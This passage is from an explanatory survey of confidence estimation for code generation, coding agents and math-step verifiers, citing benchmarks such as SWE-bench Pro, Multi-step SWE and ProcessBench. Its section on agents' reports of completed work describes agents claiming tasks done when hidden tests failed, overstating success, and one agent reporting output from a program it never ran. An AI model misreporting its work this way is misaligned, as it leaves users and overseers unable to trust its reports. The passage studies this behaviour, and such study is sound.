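Lin and colleagues did not run tests, however. In most of the experiments, they counted a revision as correct if it matched the human programmer's version exactly or brought the code closer to it. Qwen2.5 72B exactly matched the human fix for only 3.7% of the security flaws, but 70.2% of its revisions passed an analysis tool's check that the flaw was gone. On security flaws, the lowest token probability had a rank correlation with correctness of 0.08 to 0.31 across models when correctness meant moving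 closer to the human version, and 0.00 to 0.18 when it meant passing the tool's check. The score therefore seems better at predicting whether a revision resembles the human one than whether it solves the problem.

The lowest token probability also ranked responses to reviewers' comments less well than the averages did. A request to rethink a design, for example, has many good answers, so an unlikely token may only mean that the model had several good options. Calibration was poor on this task too, with errors of up to 0.26. Fitting a separate Platt curve to each group of similar revisions reduced the error, for example from 0.21 to 0.10 for CodeLlama 70B when correctness was judged by exact match. Lin and colleagues report the best of the settings they tried, so a developer may see a smaller gain on new code.

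### Confidence that code is secure

Code can pass every ordinary test and still let an attacker in, for example by inserting a user's input directly into a database command. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) tested whether models can detect such flaws. Three models each wrote 12,000 programs for 100 Python tasks that were chosen because they invite security flaws. Each model then stated its confidence that a program was secure. A program counted as secure only if it passed the functional tests and resisted an attack.

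| Model | Working programs | Working and secure | ECE, all programs | ECE, working programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.6% | 14.0% | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54.0% | 16.8% | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 14.0% | 6.2% | 0.41 | 0.29 |

All three models were overconfident, but the figures for all programs exaggerate the problem. The prompt told the models to assume that the code passed its functional tests, but the labels counted every broken program as insecure. A model could therefore receive a penalty for correctly judging that a program would be secure if it worked. The last column is a fairer measure because it leaves out the broken programs. The average gap between confidence and accuracy there was still 15 to 29 percentage points.

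The models were even more overconfident that their code worked, with an ECE of 0.77 to 0.78 for Qwen3-Coder-Next. Siddiq and colleagues suggest that security flaws are often visible in the code, while passing the tests also depends on information the model lacks, such as the software environment and the exact output format. Calibration was worse still for security patches to whole repositories.

One of the paper's methods, sampling-based consistency, has an ECE of nearly zero. Its score is the share of a task's 20 programs that pass the tests used for marking, so it isn't usable as a confidence score, because anyone who could compute it would already know which programs were secure. The paper also gives two different rates, 33.9% and 16.9%, for how often GPT-4o-mini gave insecure code at least 80% confidence, so its exact figures need some caution.

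### Grouping programs by what they do

Sampling agreement works well for short answers, but correct programs can differ in almost every line. Functional clustering, a method from Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025), in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, solves this by comparing outputs instead of text:

1. The model writes n programs for the same task.
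2. A model writes m inputs for the task, without saying what the outputs should be.
3. Every program runs on every input, in an isolated environment.
4. Programs with the same output on all the inputs form a group.
5. The confidence is the size of the largest group divided by n.

If the confidence reaches a chosen threshold, the system returns any program from the largest group. Otherwise it gives no answer.

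Suppose the task is to return the second-highest score in a list. The model writes ten programs and three lists to try them on.

| Programs | Output for [1, 2, 3] | Output for [5, 5, 3] | Output for [−4, −1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven | 2 | 3 | −4 |
| Two | 2 | 5 | −4 |
| One | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The seven programs in the largest group ignore repeated scores. Some might sort the list while others use a loop, but they behave the same way, so the confidence is 7/10 = 0.7. Two programs count the tied score twice. The last one has an ordinary bug. It starts its running maximum at zero, so it fails when all the scores are negative.

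The result depends on the inputs. With only the first list, all ten programs would agree and the confidence would be 1.0. With the first two lists it would be 0.8, because the program with the bug would join the largest group. If two programs differ on a share δ of possible inputs, the chance that m random inputs all miss the difference is

(1 − δ)ᵐ

If two programs differ on 10% of inputs, the chance that a random sample misses the difference is 35% with ten inputs and 0.5% with fifty. But a model's inputs aren't random. If it writes programs that don't handle ties, it may also leave ties out of the inputs.

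The number of programs sampled matters too. If the group's true share is 0.5, there is a 17% chance that at least seven of ten samples will belong to it. With 100 samples, the chance that at least 70 will is below 0.03%. Ravuri and Amarasinghe describe this as an exponential guarantee of reliability, but it only covers bad luck in sampling, not how often a large group is correct.

A test of the method on LiveCodeBench used 100 programs per task, half from GPT-4o and half from Claude 3 Haiku. The average program was correct 35.1% of the time, while a program from the largest group was correct 50.9% of the time. With a threshold chosen to allow a 2% error rate, the method answered 36.8% of the tasks. With a threshold of 0.57, it answered 15.6% and made no errors.

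These results are strong but less certain than they look. The 15.6% is 33 tasks out of 212, and with no errors in 33 tasks, the true error rate could still be as high as 9%. The researchers also seem to have set the thresholds on the same tasks they report, which would make the reported error rates too low. They left out seven tasks that have more than one valid output, such as a list in any order. On these tasks, two correct programs can give different outputs, and the method can't distinguish that from an error.

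The group's share is also not a calibrated probability. Every group with a share above 0.57 was correct, so a share of 0.6 should have corresponded to a confidence close to 1. The share ranks programs well, and a recalibration curve could turn it into a probability.

Newer models also benefited. For each of five models, Ravuri and Amarasinghe set the threshold so that the system solved as many tasks as the model would solve on average in a single attempt. The table shows how many wrong programs the system returned at that threshold.

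| Model | Tasks solved | Wrong programs, single attempt | Wrong programs, with clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 67.8% | 32.2% | 11.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.5% | 33.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 46.0% | 54.1% | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o | 36.9% | 63.1% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 21.7% | 78.3% | 12.3% |

The method takes a lot of compute, because the model has to write up to 100 programs for each answer, as well as the inputs. That is too slow for a developer who wants suggestions while typing, but it may be acceptable for code that will run without review.

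### When most of the programs share a mistake

Clustering relies on incorrect programs behaving differently from one another. Programs with random slips usually do, but a misreading of the task can make most of the programs wrong in the same way. In the example, the task doesn't specify how to treat ties. If the tests require an output of 5 for [5, 5, 3], the two programs in the minority are right and the system returns a wrong program with a confidence of 0.7. Sampling 100 programs instead of ten would measure the agreement between programs more precisely, but wouldn't correct the misreading.

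Only four HumanEval tasks had a wrong program with confidence above the threshold, and Ravuri and Amarasinghe traced all four to a misunderstanding of the task. When they added a clarifying sentence to each description, GPT-4o solved all four with high confidence. A confident wrong answer can therefore indicate an ambiguous description, but nobody can tell that the answer is wrong without the tests.

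On LiveCodeBench, the largest group was wrong on about half the tasks. The most common fault was slowness, which affected 52 tasks. On another 22, the programs were incomplete or had a one-line mistake, on 17 they used an unsuitable algorithm, and on 14 they overlooked a constraint in the description. Without those last 14 failures, the system could have answered 27.3% of the tasks with no errors instead of 15.6%, because even a few confident mistakes raise the confidence threshold for every other task.

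More attempts don't solve such tasks. Rathnasuriya and Yang sampled 50 programs for each of the 378 tasks in MBPP+. CodeLlama failed all 50 attempts on about 90 tasks, and each of the other three models did so on 45 to 57. Any group of agreeing programs on one of these tasks is wrong, so a confidence score can only help if the failing programs disagree.

Using several models partly solves this problem, because they may misread a description in different ways. In *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that semantic entropy tracked correctness on LiveCodeBench more closely when measured over programs from several models than over programs from one. Models trained on similar data may still share a misreading, particularly one that most people would also make.

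### Tests the model writes for itself

A model can also write complete tests, each with an input and the output it expects. Bei Chen and colleagues used such tests in *CodeT* (2022). The method runs all the sampled programs on all the model's tests and groups the programs that pass the same ones. In its basic form, the score of a group is

score = (number of programs in the group) × (number of tests they pass)

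On HumanEval, choosing a program from the highest-scoring group raised the accuracy of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 from 47.0% to 65.8%. The score would need recalibration before it could be used as a confidence, because it is not a probability.

Suppose the model writes four tests for the example. It expects 2 for [1, 2, 3], 3 for [5, 5, 3], −4 for [−4, −1] and, by mistake, 9 for [9, 7]. The group of seven passes the first three tests and scores 21. The group of two scores 4, and the program with the bug scores 2. The faulty fourth test doesn't affect the scores, because every program fails it. But if the task's real tests expect 5 for [5, 5, 3], the model's second test is wrong too, in the same way as the seven programs. Those programs outnumber the group of two by 7 to 2, and the wrong test widens their lead to 21 to 4 in score.

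Noah Shinn and colleagues' *Reflexion* (2023) showed the effect of wrong tests. In it, GPT-4 wrote tests for its own programs and revised the programs that failed them.

| Problem set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Correct, if the program passed its own tests | Correct, if it failed them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 80% | 91% | 99% | 40% |
| MBPP | 80% | 77% | 84% | 59% |

When GPT-4 wrote its own tests, passing them was strong evidence that a program was correct on HumanEval but weak evidence on MBPP. Most of the MBPP programs that failed these tests were actually correct, so GPT-4 sometimes tried to fix code that already worked. Newer models probably write fewer wrong tests, but because reliability differed between the two problem sets, a developer should measure it on similar tasks before trusting the tests.

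Ravuri and Amarasinghe had the model write only test inputs, because an input can't be wrong in the way an expected output can. But if all ten programs crash on an empty list, grouping them by behavior gives a confidence of 1.0, even though a single test with the right expected output would reject them all.

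## Can a coding agent predict whether it will complete a task?

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads files, edits them, runs commands and tests, and sees the results before choosing its next action. Its output is a long series of actions, but it is usually judged only on the code it leaves at the end. A confidence estimate made before the work could help avoid a hopeless attempt. During the work, the agent could use an estimate to decide whether to stop and ask for help, and an estimate made afterwards could help decide whether a person needs to review the change.

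Comparing many attempts works well for short programs but takes a lot of computing time for coding agents, because a single attempt can last minutes or hours. Most researchers therefore ask the model to estimate the probability that it will complete the task.

### Estimates before and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three models on 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects. These changes average 107 lines across about four files. A second copy of each model estimated the first copy's chance of success before and after the work. For the first estimate it could read the task and the project's code, and for the second it could also read the finished patch (the proposed change). It could not run code in either case. This kept it from seeing test results, but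 also ruled out the kind of evidence that works best on short programs.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
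| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Every average prediction was far too high. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 0.7 or higher, while only 11% of those for successful attempts were below 0.3. Always predicting a model's actual success rate would give a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.23 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The models' best scores across the table's three conditions were 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26 respectively, so their estimates did worse than a constant forecast that uses no information about the individual task.

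Estimates made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than those made after it, even though the models had more information by then. The difference could easily be due to chance. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% interval was 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. Kaddour and colleagues find it suggestive that all three models show the same pattern, but the models worked on the same 100 tasks, so the three results aren't independent.

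One possible explanation is that a plausible patch makes the model give less weight to the task's difficulty. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before starting, the model estimated a 45% chance of success because of uncertainty about the exact name the browser engine uses for the setting. After reading a tidy patch, the model raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

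Success is more predictable than these AUROCs suggest. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.863 for an ordinary classifier that uses features of the task, the project and the human programmer's fix. This suggests that much of the outcome depends on how large and complicated the right change is. An agent would have to estimate that, because it doesn't have the fix before it starts, so 0.863 isn't a fair target for it.

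### Estimates during the work

Kaddour and colleagues also had the second copy read the record of the agent's work at three points and estimate its chance of success.

| Average prediction | A quarter done | Half done | Three quarters done | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 27% |

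Average confidence fell by about the same amount on attempts that later succeeded as on those that failed, and the two averages stayed within five percentage points of each other. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on the successes. Its ECE was lowest halfway through, at 0.19, because its falling average estimate was then passing the true success rate. Its AUROC at that point was only 0.52. By the time the patch was finished, Claude's average estimate had risen back to 61%.

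A forecaster who is calibrated at every stage can't have a drifting average. Let Y be 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let Fₖ be the true probability of success given everything known at stage k. Then

average of Fₖ = P(Y = 1), for every k

Forecasts for individual tasks should move toward 0% or 100% as evidence comes in, but if they are calibrated, their average should stay the same. If the average falls from 67% to 47% on the same set of tasks, the forecasts must be miscalibrated at one or more stages.

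Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found drift in the opposite direction. They gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and asked for an estimate after every command, up to a limit of 70 commands. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first because they quickly became confident on tasks they went on to solve. It then fell below its starting value as their confidence on the other tasks slowly caught up.

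Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, which may treat each completed action as progress. Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy and prompted it to look for signs of confusion, and such a reader may mistake unfinished work for failing work. The direction of the drift may therefore depend more on the role and the prompt than on the model.

Barkan and colleagues also found that four of the ten models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 without reasoning and o1) ranked tasks significantly better after submitting their work than after the first command. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the other experiment, where early estimates were better, because the model there could explore the project at length before estimating. Models with reasoning switched on did no better than the others.

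Token probabilities may also help in judging an agent's work. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) tests several scores on the easier question of whether an agent's code will run without raising an error, though code that runs can still do the wrong thing. For Qwen3-Coder-480B, the average token probability of the last block of output had an AUROC of at most 0.70, while HTC, another method that uses the agent's token probabilities, reached 0.85.

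### Looking for bugs

Asking the reviewing copy to search for bugs before giving its estimate reduced the average prediction by 12 to 15 percentage points. For example, one patch for the website Open Library was meant to add a book identifier to search results. The ordinary reviewer considered the one-line addition sensible and gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs gave it 25% because it found that a later function would still leave the identifier out, and the patch did fail. The bug search took about twice as many steps and cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

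Lowering the estimates is bound to improve calibration when they are too high and most attempts fail. To find out whether the search did more than lower the estimates overall, Kaddour and colleagues measured how far it lowered them for successful patches and for failed ones.

| Average reduction | Successful patches | Failed patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
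| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

For GPT-5.2-Codex, the search corrected only the average estimate, and subtracting 12 points from every estimate would have done about as well. For the other two models, the reviewer seems to have found real faults, and the AUROC also rose, but neither model's difference between successes and failures is statistically significant.

Platt scaling on GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary reviews gave an ECE of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the search for bugs. This looks like a near-perfect result, but the fitting method almost guarantees it. With qᵢ as the recalibrated estimate for task i and yᵢ as its outcome, the fitted curve satisfies

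Σ (qᵢ − yᵢ) = 0

so the average estimate equals the success rate on the tasks used for fitting. The original estimates barely separated successes from failures (AUROC 0.58), so most of the recalibrated ones probably lie close to 35%, the base rate, which is enough for a very low ECE.

Kaddour and colleagues don't describe a separate set of tasks for fitting the curve, so they probably fitted and tested it on the same 100. A success rate measured on 100 tasks has a standard error of

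√(0.35 × 0.65 / 100) ≈ 0.05

which means that the average alone could easily be off by five points on new tasks of the same kind. On easier tasks, where the agent succeeds 70% of the time, the same curve would make it badly underconfident. And with estimates clustered around 35%, a gate set at 75% would send every patch to a reviewer.

Combining estimates again involved a trade-off between calibration and ranking. Taking the higher of the estimates made before and after the work gave GPT-5.2-Codex its best AUROC, 0.68, but also made it most overconfident. Taking the lower one reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.32 but left the AUROC at 0.57. Asking several models wouldn't have helped much either, because all three predicted the same outcome before the work on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

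### Patches by another model

A model might overrate patches because it wrote them. To test this, Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini each review 25 of its own patches and 25 of the other's.

| Reviewer | Average estimate, GPT-5.2-Codex's patches | Average estimate, Gemini's patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 74% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 72% |

Both models rated GPT-5.2-Codex's patches higher than Gemini's, GPT-5.2-Codex by 23 points and Gemini by 19. Kaddour and colleagues call GPT-5.2-Codex's preference for its own patches self-preference, but the simplest explanation is that those patches looked better. They may well have been better, since GPT-5.2-Codex solved more of the tasks overall. Averaged over both reviewers, the models rated their own patches at 73% and the other model's at 71%. So leniency toward their own work can't explain overconfidence of 40 or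 50 points, though the sample is too small to rule out a modest effect.

### Do models decline work they would fail?

An overconfident agent can still make good decisions if it learns how much to discount its own estimates. Barkan and colleagues tested this with simulated contracts. They offered a model nine programming tasks from BigCodeBench, one at a time. For each task, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined the contract. It earned $1 for a correct program and lost $1 for a wrong one. If it accepted, it learned the result before seeing the next offer.

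The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. If it accepts a share t of the tasks it can solve and a share f of those it can't, its average profit per contract is

profit = ½ (t − f)

A model earns nothing if it accepts every contract or declines every contract, and 50 cents per contract if it chooses perfectly. A model that accepts 95% of the tasks it can solve and 85% of the others earns 5 cents per contract. If it becomes stricter and accepts 70% of the tasks it can solve and 30% of the others, it earns 20 cents, even if it ranks the tasks no better than before.

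Claude Sonnet 3.5 improved in this way. By the fifth contract it accepted only about half the offers, and its profit rose although its AUROC didn't. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts and earned almost nothing. Even after repeatedly failing half their tasks, all the models still predicted success more than half the time.

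The models' decisions were consistent with their stated probabilities. At any given balance, nearly all of a model's choices fit a rule of accepting contracts above a single confidence threshold, and the models were somewhat averse to risk. Their bad decisions therefore came mainly from inflated estimates. Their caution may partly reflect the instructions, which told them to decline contracts they weren't confident about and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

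The contracts also made forecasting easier than it would be in practice. Every task was one that either all the models in the original experiment had solved or none had, so a model could do well by recognizing hard tasks, without assessing its own abilities. Across all 1,140 BigCodeBench tasks, every model was overconfident before starting, though most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by their likelihood of success. Newer Claude models were less overconfident than older ones, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

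### Reports of completed work

When an agent finishes a task, it usually reports that the work is done without giving a probability that it succeeded. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) compared such reports with the results of hidden tests for nine models in use in late 2026. The benchmark has 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 large requests on the same codebase, such as moving a Lua interpreter from one version of the language to the next. The agent starts each request from the code it left after the previous one.

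Claude Opus 5.5 labeled a sample of 2,157 final reports without knowing which model had written them or whether the step had passed. Agents reported the step as complete, with no shortcomings, in 73% of the steps that passed and 52% of those that failed. Treated as a confidence score with two values, such a report has an AUROC of

0.5 + (0.73 − 0.52) / 2 ≈ 0.61

which is in the same range as the stated probabilities of the older models. Of the steps that agents reported as complete, 57% failed, compared with 65% of all steps.

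The models differed widely in how informative their reports of completion were. Of the steps Claude Opus 5.5 reported as complete, 26% had failed, compared with 43% of all its steps. For Grok 4.7 the figures were 82% and 86%, so its reports gave the user almost no information about whether a step had succeeded.

Agents typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. In a task to build a layout engine for web pages, Claude Fable 5.1 passed every public test but got the size of floating elements wrong. The public tests included two layouts with such elements, and the hidden tests included 22. Agents in successful runs more often compared their results with something independent, such as the original application. Only 12% of failed steps came close to the time limit, so agents usually had time left to act on a better self-assessment.

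Developers' own figures for false reports are far lower. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model. An automated classifier flagged 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's training episodes as having a final report that contradicted what the model had done, compared with 0.59% for the older Claude Opus 4.6 in the same environments. Anthropic designed the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, so it probably misses others.

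The two kinds of figure measure different failures. If an agent runs its tests, sees them pass and reports success, the report matches what it did, even if the hidden tests fail. Zeng and colleagues would count this as a failed step reported as complete, which happened in about a third of all steps, but Anthropic would not count it as lying. A model can therefore become more truthful about what it did without becoming better at judging whether the result works.

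*AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, also counts a report as unsupported only if the record contradicts it. In all nine unsupported reports, the agent claimed that the work was complete. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted partial completion or failure, so these admissions seem much more reliable than claims of success. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on two test cases, but it had never run that version of the program.

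Other reports claim more than a true result supports. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to restore the indexes of database tables. After two relevant tests passed, the agent reported that all tasks were complete, but its code skipped the indexes for tables that already had a certain kind of key. Overstated success accounted for 69% of the unfaithful claims in the study.

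Deliberate shortcuts seem to be rarer on small jobs. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 agent configurations on small projects, each containing a shortcut that looked like a finished solution. In 12 runs each, most configurations never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut, and two did so twice.

### How success falls along a long task

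On Multi-step SWE, an agent solves a task only if it passes every step. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model, passed 56.8% of steps but solved 18.5% of tasks.

Zeng and colleagues divided each task into fifths and measured how many runs had passed every step so far.

| Runs still on track | First fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.7% | 19.2% |
| All nine models | 34.9% | 9.0% |
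| Grok 4.7 | 13.1% | 1.4% |

The sharpest drop came between the first and second fifths for every model. Agents also passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a passed step, but only 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. Earlier mistakes cause some of this gap, since most of the hidden tests recheck old features. Differences between models and tasks must also cause some of it, because strong models and easy tasks produce runs of passes.

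Suppose a task has eight steps and an agent always has a 70.2% chance of passing a step after passing the previous one. Once it has passed the first step, a good forecast for the whole task is 0.702⁷, or 8%. The forecast should be 24% after four passed steps, 70% after seven, and 0 after any failed step. About 35% of the runs that pass the first step also pass the next three, so the average forecast across all runs that passed the first step is still 8% after four steps (0.35 × 24%). Confidence fell steadily in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment and rose steadily in Barkan and colleagues', and neither trend resembles this pattern.

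Real runs that start well do better than the example. About a quarter of those on track in the first fifth were still on track in the last fifth, probably because early success is a sign of an easier task or a stronger model. A good forecast should therefore rise faster after each pass than it does under the simple formula. But the agent doesn't see the hidden tests, so it first has to judge whether its earlier steps passed, and the completion reports show that most models do this poorly.

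Chance also limits how accurate a forecast made before the work can be. Gemini 4 Argon solved 27.5% of the tasks at least once in four attempts, but only 10.1% of its attempts succeeded. For many tasks it can solve, the right forecast for a single attempt is therefore well below 100%, however well the forecaster understands the task and the model.

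## Can a model find the step where a derivation goes wrong?

When a coding agent works through a chain of requests, hidden tests can show which request it failed. A mathematical derivation has no such tests, so a person or a model has to find the mistake by reading. Most researchers ask only for the first error, which avoids having to decide how to mark the steps that build on it.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, define the task formally. A verifier receives a problem and a solution with steps s₁ to sₙ, and returns a number i. If i is between 1 and n, step i is the first error, and if i is −1, the solution has none. (The benchmark itself counts steps from 0.) Suppose the problem is to solve 5(x − 2) = 3x + 4, and a model writes:

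1. Expanding the left side gives 5x − 10 = 3x + 4.
2. Subtracting 3x from both sides gives 2x − 10 = 4.
3. Adding 10 to both sides gives 2x = −6.
4. Dividing by 2 gives x = −3.

The verifier should return step 3, because adding 10 to both sides gives 2x = 14, so x is 7. Substituting −3 into the equation gives −25 on the left and −5 on the right, which proves that the solution contains an error but doesn't show where. A verifier that names step 4 gets no credit.

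### ProcessBench and its score

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions by 12 open models to problems from GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competitions), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (olympiads). Experts with doctoral-level training looked for the first error in each solution and could consult a reference solution. Three experts first examined each solution, and Zheng and colleagues added up to two more until three agreed. They discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three experts agreed.

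The score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies. Let a be the share of flawed solutions for which the verifier names exactly the right step, and b the share of correct solutions that it passes:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A verifier with a = 80% and b = 40% scores 53%, although the ordinary average of a and b is 60%. If it reports errors more readily and reaches a = 85% and b = 10%, its score drops to 18%. A verifier that reports an error in every solution scores 0 no matter how many errors it locates correctly, and so does one that never reports an error.

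*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that guessing from a step's position alone finds, at best, about 19% to 23% of the errors in flawed solutions. Qwen2.5 7B, a small model, found 52% on GSM8K and 33% on Omni-MATH.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

Zheng and colleagues compared general models, which they asked to criticize each solution, with process reward models (PRMs), which are trained to score each step. The table adds three later verifiers: Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, from 2025, and GPRM and FxAI-DM, both from November 2026. GPRM is by Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (*GPRM*, 2026). Agnihotri and Kapoor (*Calibrated Decision Rewards*, 2026) tested FxAI-DM for FuturixAI, the company that built it.

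| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd 7B (PRM) | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B trained on PRM800K (PRM) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (PRM) | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
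| GPRM 14B (PRM that writes critiques) | 74.7 | 79.3 | 73.9 | 75.3 | 75.8 |
| FxAI-DM 27B | 81.6 | 79.9 | 73.6 | 73.7 | 77.2 |

In 2024, process reward models (PRMs) did worse than the better general models, and reasoning models did best. OpenAI's o1-mini has the highest score in the comparison that Zhang and colleagues published in November 2026, but all the general models in their table date from 2024, so it doesn't show whether newer ones do better.

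The one result for a strong model of late 2026 comes from *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026), which tested Claude Opus 5.5 as an automatic marker on 200 solutions from GSM8K and MATH, the easier half of the benchmark. Given reference solutions, Claude located 85% of the errors exactly and passed 97% of the correct solutions, for an F1 of 91%. Without reference solutions, o1-mini also averaged 91% across its scores on the two sets.

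The labels may limit both models' scores. On flawed solutions from these two sets, the first three experts all agreed only 59% to 67% of the time, and Claude's answer was within one step of the label for 94% of the errors. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically alike and close to the highest score the benchmark allows. The easier half of ProcessBench probably meets that definition. o1-mini had more room to improve on the olympiad half, and the benchmark as a whole still distinguishes well between small verifiers.

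### Harder tests

In PRMBench, a model judges every step of a solution. A language model inserted errors into correct solutions, and people checked the results. GPRM 14B scores 74.6 on PRMBench and o1-mini scores 68.8, but o1-mini scores higher on ProcessBench. GPRM may have an advantage on PRMBench because its training data also included solutions with inserted errors. Such errors may not resemble the ones models make naturally.

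DeltaBench (2025) uses long chains of thought from reasoning models. These often include attempts that the model later abandons, so a verifier has to distinguish discarded mistakes from those that affect the answer. In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) cite DeltaBench as evidence that even strong process reward models and critics still struggle to find errors.

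*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 80 problems from recent olympiads and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve them. Experts spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps of 200 solutions. Most of the problems ask for a proof or another open-ended answer, so a verifier can't rely on knowing the result. Verifiers that did well on ProcessBench were much worse at identifying the first error in these solutions.

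| Verifier | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.0 | 2.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 8.4 |

GPT-5 scored highest, at 69.7, followed by the open model gpt-oss-120B at 60.6. The weak verifiers failed because they accepted nearly everything. Llama's accuracy averaged 49.4% over flawed and correct solutions, and its F1 was 2.5. Together, these figures mean that it passed about 98% of the correct solutions and located about 1% of the errors.

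Random guessing on this task would score far below the 50 that Pandit and colleagues assume. The solutions average about nine steps, so a guesser that rejects half the solutions and picks a step at random in each would find about 5% of the errors and score about 10. The two Qwen PRMs were therefore well above chance, but Skywork-PRM-7B was not.

A verifier's score also depends on how it works through the solution. When Pandit and colleagues had models judge every step and took the first rejected step as the answer, GPT-5's score rose from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 62.8, but ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B's fell from 45.2 to 33.6. Longer reasoning raised gpt-oss-120B's score for judging all steps from 61.5 to 74.6. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 short attempts by the smaller gpt-oss-20B hardly helped. If a model misses a gap whenever it reasons briefly, a majority vote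 won't correct the error.

### How process reward models learn

A typical PRM is a language model with a small added output that gives a score rₜ between 0 and 1 at the end of each step. It reads the problem and the steps so far, but not the later ones. The first step with a score below some threshold is its answer. With yₜ as the label of step t (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), training minimizes

−Σ [yₜ ln rₜ + (1 − yₜ) ln(1 − rₜ)]

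Testing whether a model can find the wrong step is hard mainly because of the labels. OpenAI's PRM800K (2023) has human labels for steps in model-written solutions to MATH problems. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that the labeling of each solution stops at its first error. The labels therefore don't show how a model might recover.

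Math-Shepherd (2024) replaced human labels with automatic ones by having a model continue the solution K times from each step. A step's soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer, and its hard label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise.

In the algebra example, suppose K is 8 and six continuations from the false step 3 end at x = −3. In the other two, the model checks its result, finds the error and corrects it to get x = 7. The soft label is 0.25, but the hard label is 1, so a PRM trained on the hard label learns to score the false step as correct. On difficult problems, hard labels can also mark a sound step as wrong. If the model finishes correctly from a sound step only one time in ten, there is a 43% chance (0.9⁸) that all eight continuations fail and the step gets a hard label of 0.

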